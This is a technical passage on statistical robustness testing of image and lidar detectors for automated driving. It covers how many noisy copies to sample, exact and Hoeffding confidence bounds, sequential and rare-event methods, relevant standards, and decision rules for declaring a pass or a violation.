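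The final bound is a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about one crash in 125 hours of driving. The true rate could be much lower, because the calculation assumes an intersection every 500 metres, a stopped car at every intersection, and a crash whenever there are 14 misses.

However, the calculation is too optimistic in one respect. Salay and colleagues point out that assuming independent misses is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the car once is likely to miss it in all subsequent frames. If the detector failed in every frame on one stopped car in 1,000, that alone would add about 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the total they calculated.

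Simulations also show that the length of a gap in detection matters more than the total number of misses. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another could avoid a collision even with a low overall detection rate, provided each gap was short. The tolerable gap length depends on the vehicle's software. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of highway runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and started to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. An attack caused these gaps, but such a controller would presumably react the same way to a gap caused by noise.

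Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the stopped-car example to a camera detector. They grouped street photographs by weather, scene, time of day, brightness and contrast, and excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable. In the remaining conditions, their upper estimate of the miss rate was still 23%. They counted every missed car as a crash instead of calculating the chance of 14 misses, and got a hazard rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 2,000 times the bound from the lidar study. Part of the difference is due to the detector and the images, but much of it comes from ignoring the tracker. Counting every miss as a crash is far too pessimistic when misses are scattered, but about right when the detector never detects the car.

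### From the system target to the noise limit

A requirement that applies to each pedestrian separately avoids much of the problem with independence. With the scene fixed, misses caused by fresh noise are independent. Distance and pose may change from frame to frame, but the binomial formula still gives an upper bound if the miss probability is at most κ in every frame.

Some approaches will break that condition. Let β be the share of approaches in which the miss probability exceeds κ in at least one frame, and let F(κ) be the chance of fewer than 3 hits in 10 frames at a miss probability of κ. The chance that the system fails to confirm a pedestrian is then at most

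β + (1 − β) × F(κ)

For κ = 0.2 and a target of one failure in 10,000, β must be at most about one in 45,000. If β is one in 1,000, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and tightening κ from 0.2 to 0.01 lowers it only to 1.0 × 10⁻³. In a system that combines several frames, the difficult scenes therefore matter far more than the exact value of κ. Showing that β is small requires testing more scenes, not more noisy copies of the same images.

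A limit well below 0.2 can still make sense. Some cameras blend successive frames to reduce noise, so part of the noise carries over from one frame to the next. Other systems may have to react to fewer frames, so they can tolerate fewer misses. In either case, the engineers should be able to show how the limit follows from the design.

Some published requirements give a miss rate without deriving it from a hazard. For example, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, require a drone detector to miss fewer than 20% of drones, and explain that the precise requirements are confidential. Their formal list mistakenly demands "a non missed UAV rate of less than 20%", which, taken literally, would require the detector to miss more than 80% of drones.

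### Standards and regulation

The main standards and laws leave the developer to choose σ, the number of noisy copies and the tolerated miss rate.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives background on existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proofs. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, developers must state a stability property, which is a form of prediction preservation.

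Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest to the noise test. The draft ISO (2025) circulated in December 2025 mentions Gaussian noise as an example but doesn't specify its strength. Developers must specify the disturbances and their intensity, and set and justify their own thresholds. They must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, which could include noise in low light. Developers who set no threshold at the outset must set one later, taking the network's baseline performance into account. This is risky for a safety requirement, because a threshold based on what the network can already do may have little to do with the hazard. In June 2026, ISO still listed Part 3 as a draft, with voting closed.

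For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) requires pass/fail criteria for every test case. It covers AI in all kinds of safety-related systems in series-production vehicles, so the manufacturer has to supply the figures for a particular camera and detector. ISO has had it marked for revision since February 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024. According to Pai, the guidance does not explain how to derive performance requirements from a safety target or which values are admissible. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) expect that EASA might require confirmed robustness for certification. They chose noise bounds between 0.05 and 0.2 per pixel value for their tests of an Airbus prototype.

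Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but it sets no numerical limits. It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which fall under separate EU approval rules, although future legislation under those rules must take the Act's requirements into account.

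## How many noisy copies of each image to sample

The example requirement lets the detector miss each marked pedestrian on at most 1% of the noisy copies. Seeing no misses in ten copies of an image is only weak evidence that the detector meets this limit. A detector that misses the pedestrian on 1% of copies has about a 90% chance of no misses in ten, but one that misses on 20% still has about an 11% chance.

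### Misses as independent draws

A detector normally returns the same boxes whenever it receives the same pixel values, so only the noise makes the result differ between copies. Since each copy has fresh noise, a miss on one copy does not make a miss on the next any more or less likely. The N copies of an image behave like N tosses of a coin that comes up "miss" with probability p. The chance that the detector finds the pedestrian on all N copies is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing at least one miss is

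1 − (1 − p)^N

| Miss probability p | 10 copies | 100 copies | 299 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.0% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Simple mistakes can break the independence between noisy copies. If the program restarts its random number generator with the same seed for every batch, ten batches of 100 copies contain only 100 distinct copies, each repeated ten times. Software that carries information from one image to the next, such as a tracker, also makes successive results depend on each other, so testers have to reset it before each copy.

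The formula does not include the number of pixels, so 299 copies reveal as much about p for an image with 1,228,800 pixel values as for a flower described by four measurements. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, warn that plain sampling is bound to fail when the input has many features, because nobody can draw enough samples to explore the whole region around it. That is a fair objection when the goal is to find every possible failure, but it does not apply to estimating how often failures occur.

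### Sample sizes when no copy may fail

The simplest test passes a pedestrian only if the detector misses none of the N copies. To show that p is at most 1% with 95% confidence, N has to be large enough that a detector with p = 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

The tester therefore needs 299 copies. Any detector with a higher miss probability would pass even less often. The same calculation gives the number of copies needed for other limits.

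| Tolerated miss rate | Miss-free copies for 95% confidence | Miss-free copies for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a small limit requires about 3 divided by that limit noisy copies, with no misses among them. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many copies, but raising the confidence to 99% requires only about 50% more. Ten copies without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

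The 95% means that a detector over the limit would pass at most one such test in 20, not that this particular detector has a 95% probability of being within the limit. Testing more pedestrians makes it more likely that a bad detector will pass on some of them by chance. If 100 of the pedestrians have a true miss probability just above 1%, about five of them will pass. For 95% confidence that no such pedestrian passes in a set of 1,000, the tester can divide the 5% risk by 1,000, which raises the number of copies per pedestrian from 299 to 986.

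A zero-miss test also fails many good detectors. A detector with a miss probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, misses at least once in 299 copies about a quarter of the time. Tests that allow a few misses fail fewer good detectors but need more copies.

### Confidence bounds for any number of misses

When the detector misses k of N copies, the tester can compute the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

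Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Statistics software solves this equation directly. For k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives the zero-miss numbers above.

Hoeffding's bound is simpler and more cautious. With confidence 1 − α,

p ≤ k/N + √( ln(1/α) / 2N )

| Misses | Observed rate | Exact 95% upper bound | Hoeffding's 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
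| 0 of 299 | 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 80 of 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.96% | 2.0% |

With the exact bound, 80 misses in 10,000 copies are enough to show that the detector meets the 1% limit, but 1,000 copies with 8 misses are too few. Hoeffding's bound can't show it from either sample. It would need 14,979 copies without a miss to show that p is at most 1%, fifty times as many as the exact bound, because it doesn't account for the fact that counts vary much less when p is close to 0 than when it is close to one half.

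The exact bound is the better choice for the verdict on one pedestrian, where every copy has the same miss probability and the result is simply found or missed. Hoeffding's bound is useful where those conditions fail. It also covers the average of scores between 0 and 1, such as the IoU of the pedestrian's box, and the overall miss rate of a fixed set of images with different miss probabilities. Testers also use it for planning, when they know nothing about p. To estimate p to within ε in either direction with confidence 1 − β, they need

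N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 copies, and for ε = 0.001 a hundred times as many. Pai calculates 26,393 images for the runway-sign detector from the same formula, with ε = 0.012 and β = 0.001.

### The SAVER toolbox and a noisy digit

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a free Python toolbox that calculates how many samples are needed and then checks the requirement. For each sample, it computes a signed distance between the network's output and the permitted set, which is negative if the output is inside the set and positive if it is outside. The size of the distance shows by how much the network passed or failed.

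The toolbox offers two methods. The first uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives the same formula for N as Hoeffding's bound but limits the error at every possible distance threshold at once. In the pedestrian test, the testers could record the score of the best matching box in each of 18,445 copies and estimate the miss probability at every confidence threshold. With 95% confidence, all these estimates would be accurate to within 0.01.

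The second method, scenario optimisation, looks only at the worst sample. If even that one lies inside the permitted set, the requirement holds with confidence 1 − β. The number of samples is

N ≥ (1/Δ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

where Δ is the tolerated failure rate and e is about 2.718.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both methods on a handwritten 7. They added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25 to each pixel value, so σ was 0.5, fifty times the strength in the pedestrian example. The classifier had to recognise the 7 in at least 99% of the copies, and they asked for 99.9% confidence. The first method required 38,005 copies and the second 1,251. They concluded that the classifier did not meet the requirement.

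Both sample sizes are larger than they need to be. The second method passes the classifier only if no copy fails, so the zero-miss formula applies and gives 688 copies for the same guarantee. With 1,251 copies, a classifier with a failure rate of only 0.1% would be rejected about 71% of the time. In the first method, the permitted error of 0.01 is as large as the tolerated failure rate so, taken strictly, the inequality could confirm the requirement only if none of the 38,005 copies failed. In that case, the exact bound on the failure rate would be below 0.02%.

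The choice of formula matters more when each run is slow. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway using a noisy camera image. After 100 metres, it had to be within one metre of the centreline in 90% of runs. The first method needed 381 simulations, which took two hours, and the second needed 126. The zero-miss formula would have needed 66. This aircraft also failed to meet its requirement. For 90% of runs to stay within the limit, it would have to be 1.9 metres by the first method and 2.25 metres by the second, which is more conservative.

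### Stopping early

A detector that misses half of the first 20 copies has obviously broken a 1% limit, so there is no need to run the rest. But stopping when the result looks good lowers the test's actual confidence level. If testers run 299 copies, start again whenever a miss occurs, and accept the first series without a miss, a detector with a 1% miss probability has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

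Sequential tests can stop sampling early because they fix in advance when to check the results and divide the permitted risk among the checks. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that works this way. The user chooses a limit θ, a margin η and a risk δ. PROVERO should return "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p is at most θ, and "no" with at least the same probability if p is above θ + η. It gives no guarantee if p is between those two values.

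For the pedestrian detector, the values could be θ = 0.8%, η = 0.2% and δ = 5%, so that a "yes" rules out a miss probability above 1% with 95% confidence. The formulas then lead to at most 14 tests, each with fresh copies and a risk of about 0.36%:

1. Run 1,408 copies. If the detector misses none of them, stop with "yes".
2. Otherwise run 15 more. If it misses two or more of these, stop with "no".
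3. Run about 19,600 more. If the miss rate is at most 0.59%, stop with "yes".
4. Run a series of increasingly large tests, from 32 copies to about 43,500. Each can detect a smaller excess over 1% than the one before, and any of them can end in "no".
5. If no test has given an answer, run about 123,600 copies and compare the miss rate with 0.90%.

A flawless detector passes after 1,408 copies, and one that misses half the time almost certainly fails after 1,423. A detector close to the limit may need just over 200,000, because any test needs many copies to distinguish a miss probability of 0.9% from one of 1%.

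The procedure has a mathematical flaw, but it makes the test more cautious. To limit the risk of a wrong "no", Baluta and colleagues use an inequality that holds only for observed rates up to twice the true one, and the early tests apply it to much higher rates. In step 2, a detector with a miss probability of exactly 1% would fail 0.96% of the time, although the inequality gives a limit of 0.36%. The inequality for a wrong "yes" is sound. Testers could keep the procedure but use the exact binomial formula at every step, which would also reduce the number of copies.

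In an example by Baluta and colleagues with θ = 10%, η = 0.1%, δ = 1% and a true failure rate of 30%, early stopping gives a "no" after 4,246 samples. They compare this with more than 55 million samples for estimating the rate directly. Hoeffding's bound would reduce that to about 10.6 million, which is still about 2,500 times as many as early stopping uses.

In tests on 38 classifiers, with noise spread uniformly within a bound instead of Gaussian noise, PROVERO reached a decision in over 95% of the cases for handwritten digits and over 98% for ImageNet photographs. For the digits, with θ = 0.01%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, it needed 80,424 samples per image on average, with a median of 83,121. That median is almost exactly the length of the complete sequence of tests at these settings, so at least half of the images did not benefit from early stopping. Because the margin was ten times the limit,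 the procedure skipped the early tests that could have ended in "yes".

A "yes" at these settings rules out only failure rates above 0.11%. Testing 4,185 noisy copies without a failure would rule out the same rates at the same confidence. A fixed-size test that allows no misses is therefore hard to improve on when testers expect a detector to pass comfortably. Early stopping saves the most copies when a detector fails often.

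### Estimating very rare failures

If a car had to react to a single frame, the hazard analysis might require a miss probability p of one in a million or less. With plain sampling, showing that p is at most 10⁻⁶ takes about three million copies without a miss, and measuring a p of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% takes around 10¹¹ copies.

Multilevel splitting reaches such probabilities through a chain of more common events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score that shows how close each noisy copy comes to a failure. For a classifier this is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so a value of zero or more is a failure. For the pedestrian detector, it could be the confidence threshold minus the score of the best matching box. The method then works as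 follows:

1. Draw a set of noisy copies, for example 10,000, and compute the score of each.
2. Keep the 10% that come closest to failure. The worst score among them becomes the first level, which a random copy reaches with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Change the noise in each duplicate through many small random moves, and reject any move that takes it back below the level. The duplicates drift apart but remain typical of noise that reaches this level.
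5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher and higher levels until at least 10% of the copies fail.
6. Multiply the shares. If the copies pass eight levels and 40% of the last set fail, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻⁹.

If failures are impossible, the procedure would never end, so it stops when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports zero.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, using 500 properties that other researchers had already proved or refuted. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ samples found no failure for eight of the 172 properties that can fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On a much larger image classifier, with about two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, while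 plain sampling with five million samples took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure them.

The method needs more computation than the figure of 10,000 copies suggests, because it moves each copy 1,000 times at every level, which takes ten million runs of the network per level. Too few moves leave the duplicates too similar and distort the estimate. Larger images need more moves. For handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more.

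*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) reduces the computation by testing only whether p is below a chosen limit. Its method can work with as few as two noisy copies. At each step, it discards the copy further from failure, replaces it with a duplicate of the other, and moves the duplicate about 20 to 50 times. Each move mixes the duplicate's noise with fresh Gaussian noise and rescales the sum to keep σ the same. The network fails the test if both copies are failures at the same step, and passes if this doesn't happen within a set number of steps.

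The number of steps grows logarithmically as the limit shrinks. With two copies and 99% confidence, the test needs 64 steps for a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for 10⁻³⁰. On 100 ImageNet photographs with uniform noise and a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, testing two classifiers took an average of 1,037 to 1,537 runs per image, depending on the network and the size of the noise. Between 50% and 81% of the images passed. A zero-miss test for this limit would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ copies.

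With a limit of 1% and 50 moves per step, the method would need about 15 steps, or 750 runs, which is more than the 299 runs the zero-miss test needs. At a limit of 0.01%, it would need roughly 1,350 runs, far fewer than the zero-miss test's 29,956.

A pass is also weaker evidence than a pass in plain sampling, because the stated confidence holds exactly only if each duplicate moves often enough to become independent of the others. Tit and colleagues compared their method with a mathematical proof tool on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Even with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, their method passed nine cases that the tool had rejected. They attributed this to failures rarer than the limit. The method may instead have missed small, isolated regions of failures, which is easy with only two copies. The nine cases alone do not show which explanation is right.

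*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradient, which shows how its scores respond to each pixel value, to steer the moves towards failures. On an artificial problem with a known answer, this gave more accurate estimates for the same computing effort. The gain was small at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and large at 10⁻¹². The method requires access to the network's internals, whereas the earlier ones need only its outputs. Tit, Furon and Rousset also point out that estimates of rare events tend to be too low, because an occasional very high estimate balances many low ones. Underestimating the failure probability is dangerous in a safety case, so testers should repeat the estimate several times and look at the spread.

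None of the 15 studies of probabilistic robustness that Zhao lists tests an object detector. Splitting works best when the score rises gradually towards a failure, so detectors could be difficult for it. A detector's score may jump when non-maximum suppression switches from one box to another, or be undefined when no box matches the pedestrian.

### More images or more copies

Most projects have a limited number of runs. The best way to divide them between the number of images (M) and the number of noisy copies of each image (N) depends on what the test has to show.

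Suppose the aim is to estimate the average miss probability over all the scenes that the car will meet, with one marked pedestrian per image. If the images are a random sample of those scenes, the variance of the estimate is

B/M + W/(MN)

Here B is the variance of the miss probability across images, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to the noise within an image. Sampling more copies of each image reduces only the second term, while sampling more images reduces both.

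The within-image correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), measures how similar the results are for copies of the same image. It is 0 if every pedestrian has the same miss probability, and 1 if the detector misses each pedestrian in all noisy copies or in none. A value of 0.5 is plausible for a detector with a low average miss rate. For example, if 2% of pedestrians are each missed in half of their noisy copies and the rest are never missed, the average miss rate is 1% and the correlation is about 0.5.

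The MN runs estimate the average as precisely as MN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent runs would. With 1,000 images (M), ten copies of each (N) and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, that is 10,000 / 5.5, or about 1,800 independent runs. The following table shows other ways to divide the same 10,000 runs, with an average miss rate of 1%.

| Images | Copies of each | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error of the average miss rate |
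|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 2 | 6,667 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,818 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 0.71 |

Even with an unlimited number of noisy copies of the 1,000 images, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 2,000 independent runs. A tester who treated the 10,000 runs as independent would report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

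One noisy copy of each image is best for estimating an average if more labelled images are available. Hu and colleagues came close to this with 200 batches of 50 photographs, each with a single noisy version. But testers cannot tell a bad image from an unlucky draw with only one copy, so they need at least two copies of some images to estimate the correlation.

The limit on precision also affects comparisons between networks. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) propose a training method and compare it with others by how often networks withstand random changes of four sizes. The method's lead over the next-best one ranges from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. The smallest lead is 95.98% against 95.86% on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. With that many images, the standard error of each score can be as high as 0.2 percentage points, no matter how many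 noisy copies of each image are sampled. The 3.5-point lead is not in doubt. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.12 points is still weak evidence that the method is better.

The average also depends on which images are in the test set. If half of them show night scenes but the car drives mostly by day, the average will not describe the car's normal use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore weights the failure probability around each kind of input by how often that kind occurs in operation.

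The example requirement, however, applies to each marked pedestrian, and the 1,000 × 10 plan has too few copies per image to show that any single pedestrian is within the 1% limit. The test needs at least 299 copies per pedestrian, or 299,000 runs for 1,000 images with one pedestrian each. One run tests every pedestrian in the image, so 250 images with four pedestrians each would need only 74,750 runs.

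A small first round can still save time. Ten noisy copies of an image are enough to reveal at least one miss for 89% of pedestrians with a miss probability of 20%, and for nearly all of those with a miss probability of 50%. Testers can run ten copies of each image in a large collection to find the difficult scenes, then test those scenes fully with fresh copies. They should not add the first ten results to the second count, because they used those results to choose the scenes.

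### Numbers of copies in published tests

Published sample sizes range from a hundred copies per image to hundreds of thousands, largely because the tests answer different questions.

| Test | Number of copies or runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 100 per image | Compare training methods over a whole test set |
| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, steering aircraft | 126 or 381 simulations | Check a 90% requirement with 99.9% confidence |
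| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, handwritten 7 | 1,251 or 38,005 of one image | Check a 99% requirement with 99.9% confidence |
| Tit and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,037 to 1,537 runs per image on average | Check whether failures are rarer than 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Scher and Trügler | 10,000 per data point (tables of measurements, not images) | Estimate how often each answer changes |
| Baluta and colleagues, handwritten digits | 80,424 per image on average | Decide whether failures are rarer than 0.01%, with a margin of 0.1% |
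| Baluta and colleagues, ImageNet | About 640,000 to 750,000 per image on average | Decide whether failures are rarer than 0.1%, with a margin of 0.1% |
| Webb and colleagues, collision network | 10,000 samples with 1,000 moves each, per level | Estimate the probability of very rare failures |

The number of noisy copies to sample depends on the purpose of the test. To check that 10,000 samples were enough, Scher and Trügler repeated the whole procedure 20 times and found a correlation above 0.999 between any two runs. This shows that the samples rank the data points reliably, but testing against a fixed limit also requires a confidence bound for each point.

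The 100 copies per image that Robey and colleagues drew are enough to compare networks, because chance errors on single images largely average out over thousands of images. They are too few to judge a single image. An image passes as right on at least 99% of its copies if at most one of the 100 fails, and an image with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, would still pass 40% of the time.

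## Setting the rule for a pass or a violation

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 2 of 100 noisy copies, and the tolerated miss rate is 1%. The observed rate is twice the limit, but so few misses could be due to chance. Testers need a decision rule to turn such a count into a verdict. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, defines a decision rule as an agreed process that leads from a measured value to a verdict and states how to allow for measurement uncertainty.

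### Four rules and one result

Testers could agree on any of these four rules:

1. The any-miss rule: a single miss in any copy is a violation.
2. The fixed-share rule: misses in more than a fixed share of the copies, here 1%, are a violation.
3. The proven-violation rule: testers declare a violation only if the data show that the miss probability p is above 1%. They work out how often a detector with p = 1% would produce at least as many misses as they saw, and declare a violation if the answer is 5% or less.
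4. The proven-pass rule: testers declare a pass only if the data show that p is within the limit, which means that the 95% upper confidence bound is at most 1%.

| Rule | Calculation for 2 misses in 100 copies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 2 is more than 0 | Violation |
| Fixed share | 2% is more than 1% | Violation |
| Proven violation | With p = 1%, 2 or more misses have a probability of 0.26 | No violation |
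| Proven pass | The upper bound is about 6.2% | No pass |

The probability of 0.26 is what remains after subtracting the chances of no miss and of exactly one miss:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 1 − 0.366 − 0.370 = 0.264

The last two verdicts are compatible. The 95% lower bound on p is 0.36% and the upper bound is 6.2%, so the detector could be well within the limit or far above it. ResNet50's result in the test based on human vision was inconclusive in the same way.

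With 100 copies, it takes at least four misses to prove a violation. No result can prove a pass, because even zero misses leaves an upper bound of 3.0% on the miss rate, which is above the allowed limit.

Measurement specialists have long used three of these rules under other names. JCGM (2012), a guide by an international committee on measurement, calls the fixed-share rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. The proven-pass rule is a form of "guarded acceptance", in which the measured value has to be better than the limit by a safety margin. The proven-violation rule is a form of "guarded rejection", in which the value has to be worse than the limit by such a margin. In the guide's example of guarded rejection, a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. An officer who wants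 to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

The fixed-share rule does not account for chance, so a detector with a miss probability just above 1% passes more than half the time, even with 1,000 noisy copies. UKAS says that simple acceptance on its own is not a valid decision rule. JCGM is more lenient but notes that users normally also limit the uncertainty. In one of its examples, the uncertainty of a test on a measuring instrument, taken as two standard deviations, must not exceed a third of the permitted error. An equivalent condition for a miss rate of 1% would require about 3,600 noisy copies.

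### The number of copies under the any-miss rule

The any-miss rule gets stricter as the number of copies grows. A detector with a miss probability of 0.1%, a tenth of what the example requirement allows, fails 9.5% of the time with 100 copies, 63% of the time with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000.

If a single miss counts as a violation, a detector has an even chance of failing when its miss probability per noisy copy is about 0.7 divided by the number of copies, or 0.7% for 100 copies and 0.007% for 10,000. Requiring "no misses under noise" without specifying the number of copies therefore sets no definite limit on the miss probability. A supplier could pass by testing fewer copies, and a customer could make almost any detector fail by testing more.

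The any-miss rule suits a requirement that failure be impossible, because a single miss then shows a violation. Dong and colleagues argue that perfection is neither necessary nor realistic, because every practical application has an acceptable level of risk. If the requirement tolerates some rate of misses, the any-miss rule is useful only when the number of copies is fixed and chosen to match that rate. With 299 copies and a limit of 1%, the rule is the same as the zero-miss test from the previous section, and a pass is a proven pass.

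### The burden of proof

Testers using the proven-violation rule assume that the detector meets the requirement until the data show otherwise, while those using the proven-pass rule assume that it does not. The choice matters most when there is little data. Under the proven-violation rule, a detector with a miss probability of 3%, three times the limit, is not found in violation 65% of the time with 100 copies and 97% of the time with ten. Under the proven-pass rule, no detector could pass with either number of copies.

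US agencies face the same choice when they decide whether land with radioactive residues is clean enough to release. EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026) describes a Scenario A, in which surveyors presume that the site exceeds the limit, and a Scenario B, in which they presume that it complies. The manual generally favors Scenario A, on the principle that the burden of proof should guard against the more harmful error, because releasing a contaminated site is worse than holding back a clean one.

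The scenarios also create different incentives. In Scenario A, a poor survey may force the site's operator to clean up land that was already clean, so the operator has a reason to survey well. In Scenario B, a contaminated site can be released because the survey took too few samples. EPA therefore requires surveyors to check afterwards that a Scenario B survey could have detected an excess. It accepts Scenario B where the limit is effectively zero, because nobody can prove that a site is below zero. A requirement that a detector never miss also sets the limit at zero, so testing cannot show that the miss rate is below it.

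*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that the network is robust and rejects it only if the samples contradict it. This is safe if the sample is large enough, because the method lets the user limit the risk of rejecting a robust network and the risk of accepting one that isn't robust. A tester who used the same hypothesis with too few samples would pass networks for lack of evidence against them.

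With 1,000 copies and a limit of 1%, 16 or more misses are enough evidence of a violation, and 4 or fewer are enough evidence of a pass. The following table shows how often each rule leads to its verdict at these settings.

| True miss probability | Violation: any miss | Violation: more than 10 misses | Proven violation: 16 or more misses | Proven pass: 4 or fewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.6% |
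| 0.5% | 99.3% | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 42% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 2% | over 99.9% | 99% | 85% | under 0.1% |

The proven-pass rule suits a safety claim best because it is the only one of the four rules that always limits the risk of falsely claiming that p is at most 1%. Its drawback, shown in the second row, is that a detector with half the permitted miss probability fails to prove a pass more than half the time. With 10,000 noisy copies, the same detector would pass almost every time, and each extra copy takes only a fraction of a second of computing time. The drawback would be serious in a survey of contaminated land, where every additional sample takes money and labour.

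The proven-violation rule is appropriate when someone wants to act against a detector, such as a regulator considering a recall or a customer wanting to reject a delivery. Like the police officer with the radar, they must prove the violation.

Testers can use both rules on the same count. With 1,000 copies, 5 to 15 misses would then be "undecided", and a safety case should treat that as no pass. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, present a tool that gives these three verdicts. It keeps sampling until the estimate is clearly on one side of the limit or the samples run out. They tested a classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, randomly changing the brightness and contrast, with a tolerated failure rate of 5% and at most 10,000 samples per photograph. The tool certified 434 photographs, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided.

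Because the tool can stop at any moment, it needs a special confidence bound, which requires many more copies than a test of fixed size. At a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the formula would require about 63,000 copies without a miss, compared with 299 in the fixed-size test.

### Acceptance plans

A proven-pass test of fixed size requires choosing only how many copies to run and how many misses to allow. Factories have used such acceptance plans for decades to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, trace the current ISO standards for these plans to US Army and Navy schemes from the Second World War. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one.

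Each plan in the table shows with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%, so the consumer's risk is at most 5%. The plans differ in the producer's risk.

| Misses permitted | Copies needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% | Chance of passing if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 52% |
| 7 | 1,312 | over 99.9% | 66% |

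Testers must choose the plan before they start. If they run 299 copies, see one miss, and then extend the test to 473 copies hoping to see no more, a bad detector gets two chances to pass, and the risk of passing it rises above 5%.

An acceptance plan is a fixed-share rule with a safety margin. The last plan allows misses in up to 0.53% of the copies to show that p is at most 1%. Pai's limit of 0.1 for the runway-sign detector leaves a similar margin below the tolerable 0.124. An exact binomial test would need about 1,800 independent images for 99.9% confidence, instead of 26,393.

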